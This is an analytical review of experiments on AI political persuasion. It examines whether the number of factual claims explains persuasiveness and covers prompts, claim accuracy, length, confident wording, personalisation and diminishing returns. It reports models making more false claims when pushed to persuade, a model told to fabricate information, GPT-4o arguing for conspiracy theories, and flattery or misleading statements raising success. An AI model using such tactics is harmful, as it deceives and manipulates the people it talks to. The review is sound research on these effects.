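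A rating also doesn't measure the number of claims. A chatbot that states 20 facts without naming a source could be rated lower than one that quotes three government statistics, and once a conversation is rated 5, more claims can't raise its rating. Chen and colleagues did not count claims in either experiment, and a technical fault lost the August conversations with GPT-4.1. The November conversations still exist, so running the 2025 counting procedure on them would show whether GPT-5 made more claims with the information prompt but still persuaded people less.

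### Were the newer models already full of facts?

The ratings are partial evidence against one possible explanation, that newer models make so many claims under any prompt that asking for more adds little. The four November models averaged 1.5 to 2.3 for sources and numbers with the plain prompt, and 4.0 to 4.8 with the information prompt. GPT-5 had the largest increase, from 1.8 to 4.8, and also the largest loss of persuasion.

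The plain conversations may have been full of facts without sources. However, the plain prompt asked for concise replies and the information prompt did not, which should have widened the gap in claims. The 2026 comparison with human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues can't resolve this, because it has no claim counts for models with a plain prompt.

The newness of the models can't be the whole explanation. A British experiment in September 2025, one month after the first American one, also tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Averaged across five models, the information prompt in that experiment changed opinions nearly three times as much as a varied set of other prompts did.

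### What GPT-5 stopped doing

The information prompt may also have displaced something that worked. It told models to build a logical case instead of using emotional appeals, and the plain prompt had no such restriction. The ratings show that GPT-5 changed its behaviour more than Claude did:

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | GPT-5: plain → information | Claude Sonnet 4.5: plain → information |
|---|---|---|
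| Sources and numbers | 1.8 → 4.8 | 2.3 → 4.6 |
| Calls to action | 1.8 → 1.2 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| Questions about the person | 4.0 → 2.8 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Rapport | 3.3 → 2.7 | 3.4 → 3.2 |
| Moral appeals | 3.0 → 2.2 | 3.4 → 2.6 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | 3.1 → 3.6 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Argumentative framing | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.6 → 3.1 |

Both models made fewer moral appeals, but GPT-5 also asked far fewer questions about the person and showed less warmth. It hedged more than any other model. In a conversation in the appendix, an unidentified model arguing against a $15 minimum wage supplied facts without making much of a case. It cited living-cost data and said that $15 would be too high in some counties and too low in others. It then offered one comparison after another and asked for the participant's state, household and working hours.

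Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action may explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt. GPT-5's rating for calls to action fell by 0.61 points with the information prompt, which predicts a loss of 0.23 steps on the five-point scale (0.61 × 0.379), almost exactly its actual loss of 0.24. But for Claude, whose rating fell by 0.22 points, the same method predicts a loss of 0.08 steps, and Claude gained 0.14. The calculation also leaves out that GPT-5 became less argumentative, which by itself predicts a gain of 0.17 steps.

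The ratings are therefore consistent with displacement, but we can't tell from them whether any of the lost strategies mattered, or which ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning GPT-5 a version of the information prompt with added instructions to keep asking questions and end with a clear request. If persuasion recovered while the number of claims stayed the same, that would mean the added claims hadn't reduced it.

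### Two issues in eight minutes

The American experiments used two issues, whereas the 2025 study used 707. On the full scale, nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain came from the minimum wage, where the information prompt added about 0.25 steps whichever side Claude argued. On immigration, the prompt added only about 0.03 steps, so the benefit measured for Claude depends heavily on which issues a study includes. But the prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive on both issues, so the choice of issues can't explain its reversal.

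The survey's time limit may matter as well. Chen and colleagues' survey moved people on after 500 seconds, less than the nine minutes that the average persuasive conversation lasted in 2025. A time limit affects models that write a lot the most. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other November models. People typed only 50 words to it, compared with 68 to 82 to the others, perhaps because they spent their time reading. The published word counts combine the two prompts, so they don't show whether the information prompt made this worse, but the transcripts could.

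The effect of country cannot be estimated from these data, because no one in the two experiments was asked about British politics and the 2025 study had no American participants. Estimating it would require an experiment that used the same models, prompts and outcome scale in both countries.

### Changing minds without getting signatures

The September 2025 British experiment was one of two testing whether AI can get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked with a model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation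 behind the petition. They also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8pp compared with a neutral conversation in the September experiment, and by 19.7pp in a second experiment in March 2026. The information prompt did better than prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200 at changing opinions, but not at increasing signing. In September, it increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but it increased signing by 12pp, compared with 13pp for the random prompts.

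The March experiment compared the information prompt with seven others based on research into what makes people act. The information prompt again ranked among the best for changing opinions, but it came last for signing, at 16.2pp, compared with an average of about 20pp for the other seven. A prompt that helped people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2pp. The most successful prompt, at 23.7pp, described all the strategies and let the model combine them. All eight prompts told the model to persuade the person to sign, so the lack of such an instruction does not explain the information prompt's lower result.

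In the March experiment, the strategies that people reported learning more from also changed their opinions more (r = 0.85), but reported learning had no such relationship with signing (r = −0.16). The correlations were almost the same in the September experiment, at 0.87 and −0.15, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

With only eight strategies, the March correlation of −0.16 is very imprecise. By the standard formula, its 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.61, so the March data alone can't rule out a fairly strong positive relationship. With September's 15 conditions, the interval narrows to between −0.61 and 0.39, and even its upper end is well below the correlation for opinions. Noise in the signing results can't explain the contrast either, because the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would produce. Judging by the published test, about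 two thirds of the variation between them was real.

As in the 2025 study, the learning ratings may partly reflect persuasion, which would inflate their correlation with opinion change. But that can't explain why the randomly assigned information prompt did better than other prompts on one outcome but not the other.

Opinions also changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. New facts may have little effect on a supporter who already agrees that the pigs are suffering. That person needs a reason to fill in the form now. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to campaigners' distinction between persuading voters and getting supporters to the polls.

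Some kinds of information may still help. In the last study of the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. People who talked to it gave 21.3pp more of a £1 bonus to the charity than the control group, and 14.7pp more than people who talked to professional fundraisers. But the study tested only this one prompt for the AI, so it doesn't show that these facts worked better than a story or a direct request would have. People also rated the AI above the fundraisers for explaining what a donation achieves, and by an even wider margin for helping them make a concrete plan to give.

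A mediation analysis needs separate estimates of what one more claim adds for opinions and for signatures, because the results for the two differ. For opinions, comparisons between prompts usually give a positive value. For signing, the information prompt did about 1pp worse than other prompts in September and about 4pp worse in March, so if it added claims as it did in 2025, the same method gives a value of zero or less. A larger or better-trained model might well collect more signatures, but a reliable estimate of how much its extra claims change opinions would not show that those claims produced the additional signatures.

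## Could length, confidence or accuracy explain the gains instead?

Models that make more claims usually write more words too. In the 2025 experiments, they often also got more facts wrong, and their wording may have been more confident. If people respond to one of these features, persuasion will rise with the number of claims even if the claims themselves have little effect. Length is still a serious alternative explanation. Confident wording and inaccuracy seem less likely to explain the gains, at least on political issues. No one has measured argument quality well enough to tell whether it explains them.

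### Longer replies

Long replies could persuade people for reasons unrelated to their facts. They may seem more expert, leave fewer objections unanswered, or wear people down. Stating more claims takes more words, so persuasion would rise with the number of claims even if length were the cause. None of the main analyses in the 2025 study adjusts for word count, so length could explain the gains from the information prompt, the reward model and the GPT-4o update.

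In their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same regression, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better. Claims were the better predictor even though random errors in counting them weaken their measured effect, while software can count words exactly.

However, persuaders who make many claims mostly write at length too, so the regression depends heavily on the exceptions. The main exception is the AI that had to write short, slow replies, and its results partly support length as the explanation. In the next table, words per conversation is the average number of words per reply multiplied by the average number of replies, a calculation that is not in the paper.

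| Persuader | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | about 1,900 | about 37 | 0 |
| Constrained AI | about 350 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | about 280 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |

The constrained AI and the debaters, who were equally persuasive, also wrote similar amounts.

The constraint cut the AI's words by a factor of 5.4, or about 2.4 halvings. If each halving reduced persuasion by the same amount, that amount was about 1.7pp. The debaters wrote a fifth less than the constrained AI, so on this assumption they should have trailed it by 0.6pp. That is consistent with the observed difference of 0.0pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6pp). The predicted gap based on claims instead of words was 3.6pp, far outside the interval.

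This comparison covers only one pair of groups, and the debaters may have chosen better claims. They were also about as slow as the constrained AI, so speed could explain the tie as well as length could.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand are evidence against length as the explanation. Telling GPT-4 to be concise cut its word count by slightly more than half, with no sign that it became less persuasive. If each halving of length reduced the effect by 1.7 points, the shorter replies should have lowered belief by about 1.8 points less than the baseline replies did. That is just outside the interval for the actual difference. Length may therefore matter most when replies become very short.

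### Confident wording

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation for AI's advantage over people. They recruited 1,242 people, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to persuade the quiz takers in a live chat. Each question had two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. For some quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

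Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the assigned answer was correct and 10.3 points when it was wrong. Claude used words such as "always" and "completely" at a higher rate than the human persuaders, and a mediation analysis indicated that its advantage came from this more confident wording.

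The 2026 comparison does not support the same explanation for political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for the words did not reduce AI's advantage. Using fewer of them would help the AI only if the words put people off, and in that case the adjustment should have reduced its lead.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A quiz question has a correct answer that the quiz taker may not know, so a partner's confidence is a useful clue. Confidence is less useful in an argument about immigration, because most people have heard confident people on both sides. The quiz results fit this explanation, since Claude's lead was largest when it had to defend wrong answers and presumably had fewer good facts to offer.

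The AI and human persuaders also differed. All the AI models in the political conversations had the information prompt, which pushed them towards evidence. Some of the humans were elite debaters, who have presumably practised sounding certain.

Neither experiment randomised the wording, and neither compared larger models with smaller ones or the same model before and after post-training. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o could still have made the model write more assertively as well as state more facts. Counting words such as "always" and "completely" would detect only part of such a change. "Fares rose by 4.7% in 2023" contains no such word, but it sounds as if the writer has looked the figure up. That confidence comes from stating a precise claim, so it is hard to separate from the number of claims.

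### Less accurate but more persuasive

A model that can invent facts can supply whatever statistic its argument needs. If a prompt or an update makes a model less careful about the truth, the model may make more claims, and the false ones may support its argument unusually well. Inaccuracy would then explain part of the gain in persuasiveness that seems to come from the number of claims.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. The ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share was often lower in the more persuasive conditions. The information prompt lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 in Study 3. The GPT-4o update lowered accuracy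 by 12.5 percentage points.

Some of these drops may reflect how hard the claims were to check. The information prompt asked for facts that people were unlikely to know, and a web search may fail to confirm a true but obscure fact.

A lower percentage of accurate claims does not mean fewer of them. Multiplying the published claim counts by the accuracy rates gives a rough estimate of what the information prompt added:

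| Model, Study 3 | Extra accurate claims | Extra inaccurate claims | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 |

Both models more than doubled their number of accurate claims, so true claims alone could explain the gain in persuasion. GPT-4o added nearly twice as many false claims as GPT-4.5, but its persuasiveness increased less. We would expect the opposite if false claims were especially persuasive, though the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

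Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more systematically with a regression across all their conditions:

average change of opinion = a + b × (total claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Here c is the additional persuasion from a claim being false instead of true, with the total number of claims held constant. It was not significantly positive in any of the three studies. False claims could still have had an effect, because if c is zero, a false claim adds b, the same as a true one.

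Hackenburg and colleagues also told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Persuasion was 0.73pp lower than with the ordinary information prompt (p = 0.157), which implies a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.7 to 0.3pp. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not a cause. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more inaccurate claim in every 40. Asking this model to fabricate therefore brought no large benefit, but we can infer little from this about how persuasive a conversation would be if most of its facts were invented.

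Falsehood explains even less of the gains from scale and persuasion post-training. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more accurate and more persuasive, so falsehood can't explain the gain from scale. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. At about five claims per conversation, that adds about one false claim every nine conversations, far too few to explain a persuasion gain of more than 2 percentage points. SFT made the same models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive.

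The 2026 comparison also suggests that people gave false claims about as much weight as true ones. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). If people had noticed the false claims and discounted them, accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The evidence is limited because it comes from a small number of group averages, and groups that make more claims usually make more accurate ones too.

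A claim can also be accurate but misleading, for example if a model quotes only the one year in which crime fell. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which people or AI models argued for true or false positions. In one regression, persuaders who made misleading statements had 1.58 times the odds of success (p = 0.025), which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%. In another regression, misleading statements no longer predicted success. An accuracy score would not measure this kind of deception, so the 2025 results on inaccurate claims do not rule it out as an explanation for the gains.

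### When a demand for accuracy does matter

Another 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, appears to conflict with these findings. GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, and an instruction to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, it's not obvious why banning them would reduce persuasion so much.

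The likely explanation is that more true claims were available in one experiment than in the other. A model arguing for free buses can replace an invented figure with a real one, because real evidence exists on both sides, but a model arguing that the moon landings were faked has few true facts to use. Banning false claims therefore removes most of its argument, even if each false claim was no more persuasive than a true one.

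The instruction may also have changed the conversation in other ways. A model told to be accurate may add caveats, mention evidence against the conspiracy theory, or decline to argue for it. Researchers could test the first explanation, that the model had too little material, by counting the claims that supported the theory with and without the instruction. If the number hardly changed, lack of material could not explain the loss of persuasion, and the two sets of results would be harder to reconcile.

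In the 2025 study, models could already make false claims under the ordinary information prompt, so permission to fabricate added little. The accuracy instruction, by contrast, took away false claims they had been using.

### Knowing who the person is

Personalisation could also make claims look more effective than they are, if a model given more information about someone both makes more claims and uses facts that suit them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in three ways. In Study 1, they added the participant's initial opinion and written reasons to the prompt. In Study 2, they trained models on conversations, about half of which included those details and nine others, such as age, education and political party. In Studies 2 and 3, they also gave this information to the reward model for half of the conversations.

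Personalisation added an average of 0.43pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) across all three methods, on top of an effect of 8.5pp, and no method added more than 1pp. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so it should have been about equally common with every prompt and can't explain why one prompt persuaded people better than another. It can't explain most of the reward model's gain either, since that gain was well over 1pp.

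The 0.43pp figure compares AI with AI and isolates the effect of the extra information. The effect seems much larger in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent and was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied. But that figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it includes any advantage that GPT-4 would have had without the data.

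Even so, 0.43pp measures only the value of knowing things about the person beforehand. A model without that information can still read each message and respond to it. If a woman writes that free buses would raise her council tax, the model may gain little from also knowing her age and party. A better model might use her message much more effectively than a weaker one, and personalisation experiments of this kind would not detect the difference.

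### Relevance and quality

A claim count doesn't measure whether a fact answered a person's worry about council tax, or whether the model explained why the fact matters, put its best argument first, or responded when the person changed the subject. Better models probably do all of these things better. Among the smallest models, the difference may be due to whether they complete the task.

Relevance and quality could therefore plausibly explain the roughly 2pp of the reward model's gain that the number of claims does not. The reward model could have picked a draft that addressed the person's objection even if it contained no more facts than the others. It could also have picked longer drafts, and comparing word counts with and without the reward model would show whether it did.

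The success of direct rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments, and of debaters who made few claims, also suggests that relevance and quality matter.

The quality of claims could also explain some of the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion among humans. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an AI and society researcher at the University of Washington, says it is an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. The later comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues casts some doubt on the premise that facts don't help humans, because groups of people who made more claims were also more persuasive (R² = 0.89). But the groups ranged from ordinary participants to elite debaters, who are likely to choose better facts as well as more of them, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of quality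 from that of quantity.

Asking participants to rate the arguments doesn't solve the problem. In the charity experiment, participants rated Claude above the professional fundraisers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, although Claude's instructions covered only one of them. Claude may have used some of the other six anyway, but people who find a conversation convincing may also rate it highly on every strategy.

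Labels applied to the transcripts have a different weakness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, flattery predicted success in both regressions, with odds ratios of 1.83 and 2.49. But persuaders also flattered people more when those people already agreed with them, so the flattery, like calls to action, may have followed agreement rather than produced it.

The reward model's unused drafts would allow a better test. Researchers could pair drafts that reply to the same message, contain the same number of claims and are similar in length. Judges who don't know the reward model's scores would pick the draft in each pair that better answers what the person said. If the reward model usually scored the judges' pick higher, relevance would be part of what it selects for. Researchers could then show participants one draft from each pair at random to measure how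 much relevance adds to persuasion when the number of claims stays the same.

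## Do returns flatten when a conversation already holds many claims?

Returns probably flatten as claims accumulate. In 2025, the gain per claim was about 0.4 percentage points (pp) in Study 1, where conversations averaged 3 or 4 claims, and 0.26pp in Study 3, where the information prompt produced more than 20. In 2026, the gain was only 0.17pp per claim between about 12 and about 37 claims. However, these conversations used different models and differed in other ways besides the number of claims.

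If early claims persuade more than later ones, multiplying the number of extra claims by 0.30pp understates their effect for a model that makes few claims and overstates it for a model that makes many.

### A line, a curve, a ceiling or a peak

If every claim adds the same amount, persuasion follows a straight line:

y = a + b × n

Here y is the persuasive effect, n is the number of claims, a is the effect of a conversation with no claims, and b is the gain from each claim.

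Diminishing returns can go on without end, so that each claim adds less than the one before but always something. The usual formula for this uses the natural logarithm:

y = a + b × ln(n)

On this curve, adding one claim to a conversation that already has n claims adds about b ÷ n. The return on one more claim therefore halves when the number of claims doubles, and every doubling adds the same amount, 0.69 × b. The formula can't be used for conversations with zero claims, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Such conversations are uncommon with the information prompt, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 52 among their 1,500.

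Persuasion could also plateau, with further claims adding almost nothing. Or it could peak and then decline, because too many claims tire people or make the best arguments harder to notice.

### Both curves fit

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to claims and persuasion. They compared a line with a flexible curve for model scale but report no such comparison for claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims for 13 groups of conversations, and the fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation (R² = 0.89). Neither paper's main text tests a straight line against a logarithmic curve for claims, so the choice of curve is an assumption in both.

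A straight line can fit data like these as well as a logarithm does, so an R² of 0.89 is weaker support for the logarithm than it seems. The next table shows both forms fitted to published averages, a calculation that is not in either paper. The second row uses the unconstrained AI, the constrained AI, and the elite debaters before and after coaching.

| Averages | Variation explained by a line | Variation explained by a logarithmic curve |
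|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts, 2025 | 85% | 86% |
| Four groups of persuaders, 2026 | 92% | 86% |

The differences are far too small to favour either form.

Thirteen averages are not much better for telling a line from a curve, because a line and a curve that agree at both ends differ mainly in the middle. The debaters made 3 to 5 claims per conversation, the unconstrained AI made about 37, and the constrained AI, in the middle, made about 12. The constrained AI's replies were also short and slow, so its position on the chart may reflect more than its claims. Among the human groups alone, R² is also 0.89, but there are only four groups, and a correlation that high across four points narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p ≈ 0.06).

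In Study 3, whether returns seem to flatten depends on which prompt is used as the middle point. Between the basic prompt and the information prompt, claims rose from 4.3 to 21.8 and persuasion rose by 2.8pp. With the mixed prompt as the middle point, the first 8 extra claims seem to add 0.23pp each and the next 9 only 0.10pp each. The norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the mixed prompt but persuaded no better than the basic one, so with it as the middle point, the first extra claims seem to add nothing and only the later ones increase persuasion.

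Comparing models doesn't support a logarithmic curve either. In Study 3, the information prompt roughly tripled the number of claims for every model. If all four models followed the same logarithmic curve, they should have gained about the same amount. Their gains ranged from 1.9pp to 5.0pp, and the August 2024 GPT-4o, whose claims increased by the largest factor (3.8), gained the least.

Combining studies would add data points but give a misleading curve. The median conversation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had 7 claims, and opinions in the unlabelled group moved by 12.6 points. The unconstrained AI in the 2026 comparison made five times as many claims and had an effect of 13.9pp. Together these results look like a plateau, but they aren't directly comparable, because the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change on issues with estimated effects of 10 to 21 points in the 2025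 data.

### What one more claim would be worth

Suppose that the logarithmic form is right and that the number of claims caused the whole 4.2pp difference between the constrained and unconstrained AI. Then, in a calculation that is again not from the paper:

b = 4.2 ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) = 4.2 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 3.7

| Claims already made | Gain from one more claim (pp) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.3 |
| 37 | 0.1 |

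Each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6pp.

This value of b is rough, because the interval for the 4.2pp alone allows values from 2.5 to 4.9. If short, slow replies persuade less for other reasons, b is too high. The figure for 6 claims also lies outside the range the experiment covered.

The eight prompts of 2025 give a much lower value, about 1.6. A curve that flat predicts a loss of only 1.8pp when a model goes from 37 claims to 12, while a straight line at 0.30pp per claim predicts 7.5pp. The actual loss was 4.2pp, which is some of the better evidence for flattening. The slow, short replies may well account for the 2.4pp that the curve leaves unexplained, but the line predicts too large a loss even if those replies had no effect. The relationship could still be linear if 0.30pp is too high, as it would be if the information prompt persuades people partly in ways other than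 adding claims.

Two results can't determine the shape of the curve, because many curves pass through both. The next table gives three of them. The plateau curve assumes each claim has a 9% chance of convincing someone and that people stay convinced once they are.

| Claims | Straight line (pp) | Logarithmic curve (pp) | Plateau (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
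| 37 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 74 | 20.1 | 16.5 | 14.3 |

The curves differ most beyond 37 claims, so a new experiment would be most useful there. Researchers could randomly assign a model to make about 37 or about 74 claims in replies of the same length and speed. With around 1,300 people in each group, they would have a good chance of distinguishing the logarithmic curve from the plateau. They would need far fewer people to distinguish the line from the other two.

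### The reward model's extra claim

Flattening matters for the reward model because the open models it worked with made few claims to begin with. At 0.30pp each, its 1.15 extra claims account for about 15% of its 2.32pp gain. On a logarithmic curve, the answer depends on the starting point and on b:

| Claims before | Gain from claims if b = 3.7 (pp) | Share mediated | Gain from claims if b = 1.6 (pp) | Share mediated |
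|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 52% | 0.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 33% | 0.3 | 14% |

The true starting point was probably about 4. With the steeper curve, claims explain a third to a half of the gain instead of 15%.

Most of that increase comes from the curve's steepness, not its bend. The flatter curve, fitted to the same prompts as the 0.30pp line, has nearly the same slope as that line at around 5 claims, so it gives nearly the same share. We could conclude that claims explain half of the reward model's gain only by taking b from an experiment that probably overstates it.

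### The 500 most persuasive conversations

One result from 2025 seems to count against flattening. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to estimate how persuasive AI could be with every feature at its best, so they trained a random forest to predict the average change of opinion in each condition from the study, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. They left out the first round of Study 1 because it used different issues, then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how persuasive these had been.

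The 500 conversations averaged 22.1 claims and moved opinion by 15.9pp, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4pp for the average condition. The extra 16.5 claims came with 6.5pp more persuasion, or 0.39pp per claim. If returns had flattened by 22 claims, we might expect the gain per claim to be well below 0.30pp.

The evidence is weak because the forest selected conversations for persuasiveness, not for the number of claims. It would favour the best model, prompt and post-training, whatever made them work, but dividing the gain by the number of extra claims assumes that claims caused all of it. Out-of-fold predictions don't remove this problem.

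Selection also leaves out conversations with many claims and little effect, which are the cases that would reveal flattening. The 500 selected conversations closely resemble GPT-4.5's conversations with the information prompt in Study 3, which had 22.3 claims and an effect of 15.5pp. With the same prompt, Grok-3 made 35.3 claims and moved opinion by only 11.8pp. Someone who compared only these two models would conclude that extra claims make a model less persuasive.

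Even without selection, the result would not distinguish a linear relationship from a logarithmic one. Increasing the number of claims from 5.6 to 22.1 should add 5.0pp if each claim adds 0.30pp, and 5.1pp if the gain follows a logarithmic curve with b = 3.7.

### Why the hundredth claim might matter less than the tenth

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each suggests a different curve for how persuasion changes as the number of claims grows.

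Claims may simply add up. If each one moves a person slightly, whatever came before it, the result is a straight line.

Alternatively, a person may need to meet just one argument that convinces them. If each claim has a probability p of being that argument, the chance of meeting at least one in n claims is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one claim convinces someone is 41% after 5 claims and 88% after 20. The first 5 claims therefore add 41 percentage points, and the next 15 add only 47. After 37 claims the chance is 98%, so few people are left to convince. For the coached debaters to match the constrained AI under this model, about 22% of their claims would have to be convincing if 9% of the AI's were, which is plausible given how much they had prepared.

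This formula can't fully explain persuasion, because it predicts that a conversation without claims has no effect. In 2025, deep canvassing moved opinion by 6.8 percentage points with fewer than two claims per conversation.

People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The effect of this cue could level off early, since a reader who has noticed that there are many facts may not notice whether there are 30 or 40. In the 2026 data, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05), which fits this explanation. But someone who weighs every claim carefully but can't check it would also miss the false ones. A better test would add true but irrelevant facts to a conversation, which should persuade people if they respond to quantity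 alone.

The shape of the average curve would not show which mechanism is at work. Suppose that each claim has a 30% chance of convincing each person in half of the population and a 2% chance of convincing each person in the other half. The share convinced would then be 46% after 5 claims, 58% after 10, 67% after 20, 78% after 40 and 90% after 80. Each doubling adds roughly 11 percentage points, which is close to a logarithmic curve, even though the curve for each person levels off. Researchers would need to fit separate curves for people who are easy to persuade and people who are hard to persuade.

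### Is there any sign of overload?

GPT-5 became less persuasive when it had to provide more information, but nobody has counted its claims, and its style also changed. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 13.8 points with about 18 claims and by 11.6 points with 33. Persuasion could have leveled off or even declined, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it could instead have increased by about 3 points.

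When participants in those experiments explained why GPT-4 had not changed their minds, they mentioned a lack of depth and insufficient evidence. Both are complaints about too little information, although people who reject a conclusion may find any amount of evidence insufficient.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) examines a similar question with AI models persuading other AI models. Raising the length limit on persuasive messages usually made them more successful, but not at every step, and the paper suggests that very long messages may add irrelevant material. Since the listeners were not people, these results provide little evidence about human fatigue.

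Overload might even help a persuader by leaving people less time to think of objections. If so, we might expect the effect to fade quickly, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 study five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3pp to 0.4pp. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, which counts against this explanation, though both remaining effects are too uncertain to compare precisely.

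### Running out of facts, time and room to move

Returns can also fall because a model runs out of good material. AISI suggests that models with very high information density may exhaust the reliable facts on a subject and turn to weaker or less accurate claims. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The information prompt also includes an instruction to lead with the most compelling evidence, so later claims should be weaker even when they are all true. If so, the fortieth claim adds little because it is weak, and a model with better material could avoid the flattening. Presenting the same claims in random order would show whether later claims add less because they are weaker or because they come after many others.

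How soon a model runs out of facts probably depends on the subject. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the same model with the same prompt made between 69 and 487 claims per issue. With about 25 conversations per issue, that is roughly 3 to 19 claims per conversation. About 96% of the claims were accurate, so this newer model showed little sign of running out of facts, but it made only about 8 claims per conversation, not 37.

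Reading time also limits how many claims a conversation can hold. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes 8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Twice as many claims in the same style would take 16 minutes to read, while the median conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. A model could cut this to about 9 minutes by packing claims more tightly, as the constrained AI did, but people may skim such dense text and miss some of the claims. Outside a paid survey, many people would end the conversation much sooner.

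Returns could also flatten because the opinion scale has a maximum. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by at most 10 points, however many facts they read. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7pp among those at the 75th. The smaller lead at the 75th percentile may partly reflect this limit. Average opinion is still far from the maximum, though. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it rose from 50 to 61. Flattening caused by the scale should be much weaker among people who initially oppose the policy, so researchers could detect it by fitting a separate curve for them.

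### Larger models and longer lists of facts

For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model with ten times the compute of that year's frontier models would be 1.59pp more persuasive, and one with 100 times the compute 3.19pp more. If those gains had to come entirely from extra claims, starting from 37 per conversation, the shape of the curve would decide whether they were feasible:

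| Assumed relationship | Claims needed with 10 times the compute | Claims needed with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.30pp per claim | 42 | 48 |
| Logarithmic, b = 3.7 | 57 | 87 |
| Logarithmic, b = 1.6 | 100 | 270 |
| Plateau from the earlier table | impossible | impossible |

If persuasion rises linearly with the number of claims, larger models could keep gaining by adding a few more, but if it follows the flatter logarithmic curve, they would soon need more claims than most people would read. Larger models could still become more persuasive by choosing better claims or using them more skilfully, but the number of claims would then explain less and less of the gain.

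Flattening would help smaller models catch up. On either logarithmic curve, going from 5 claims per conversation to 10 raises persuasion as much as going from 37 to 74.
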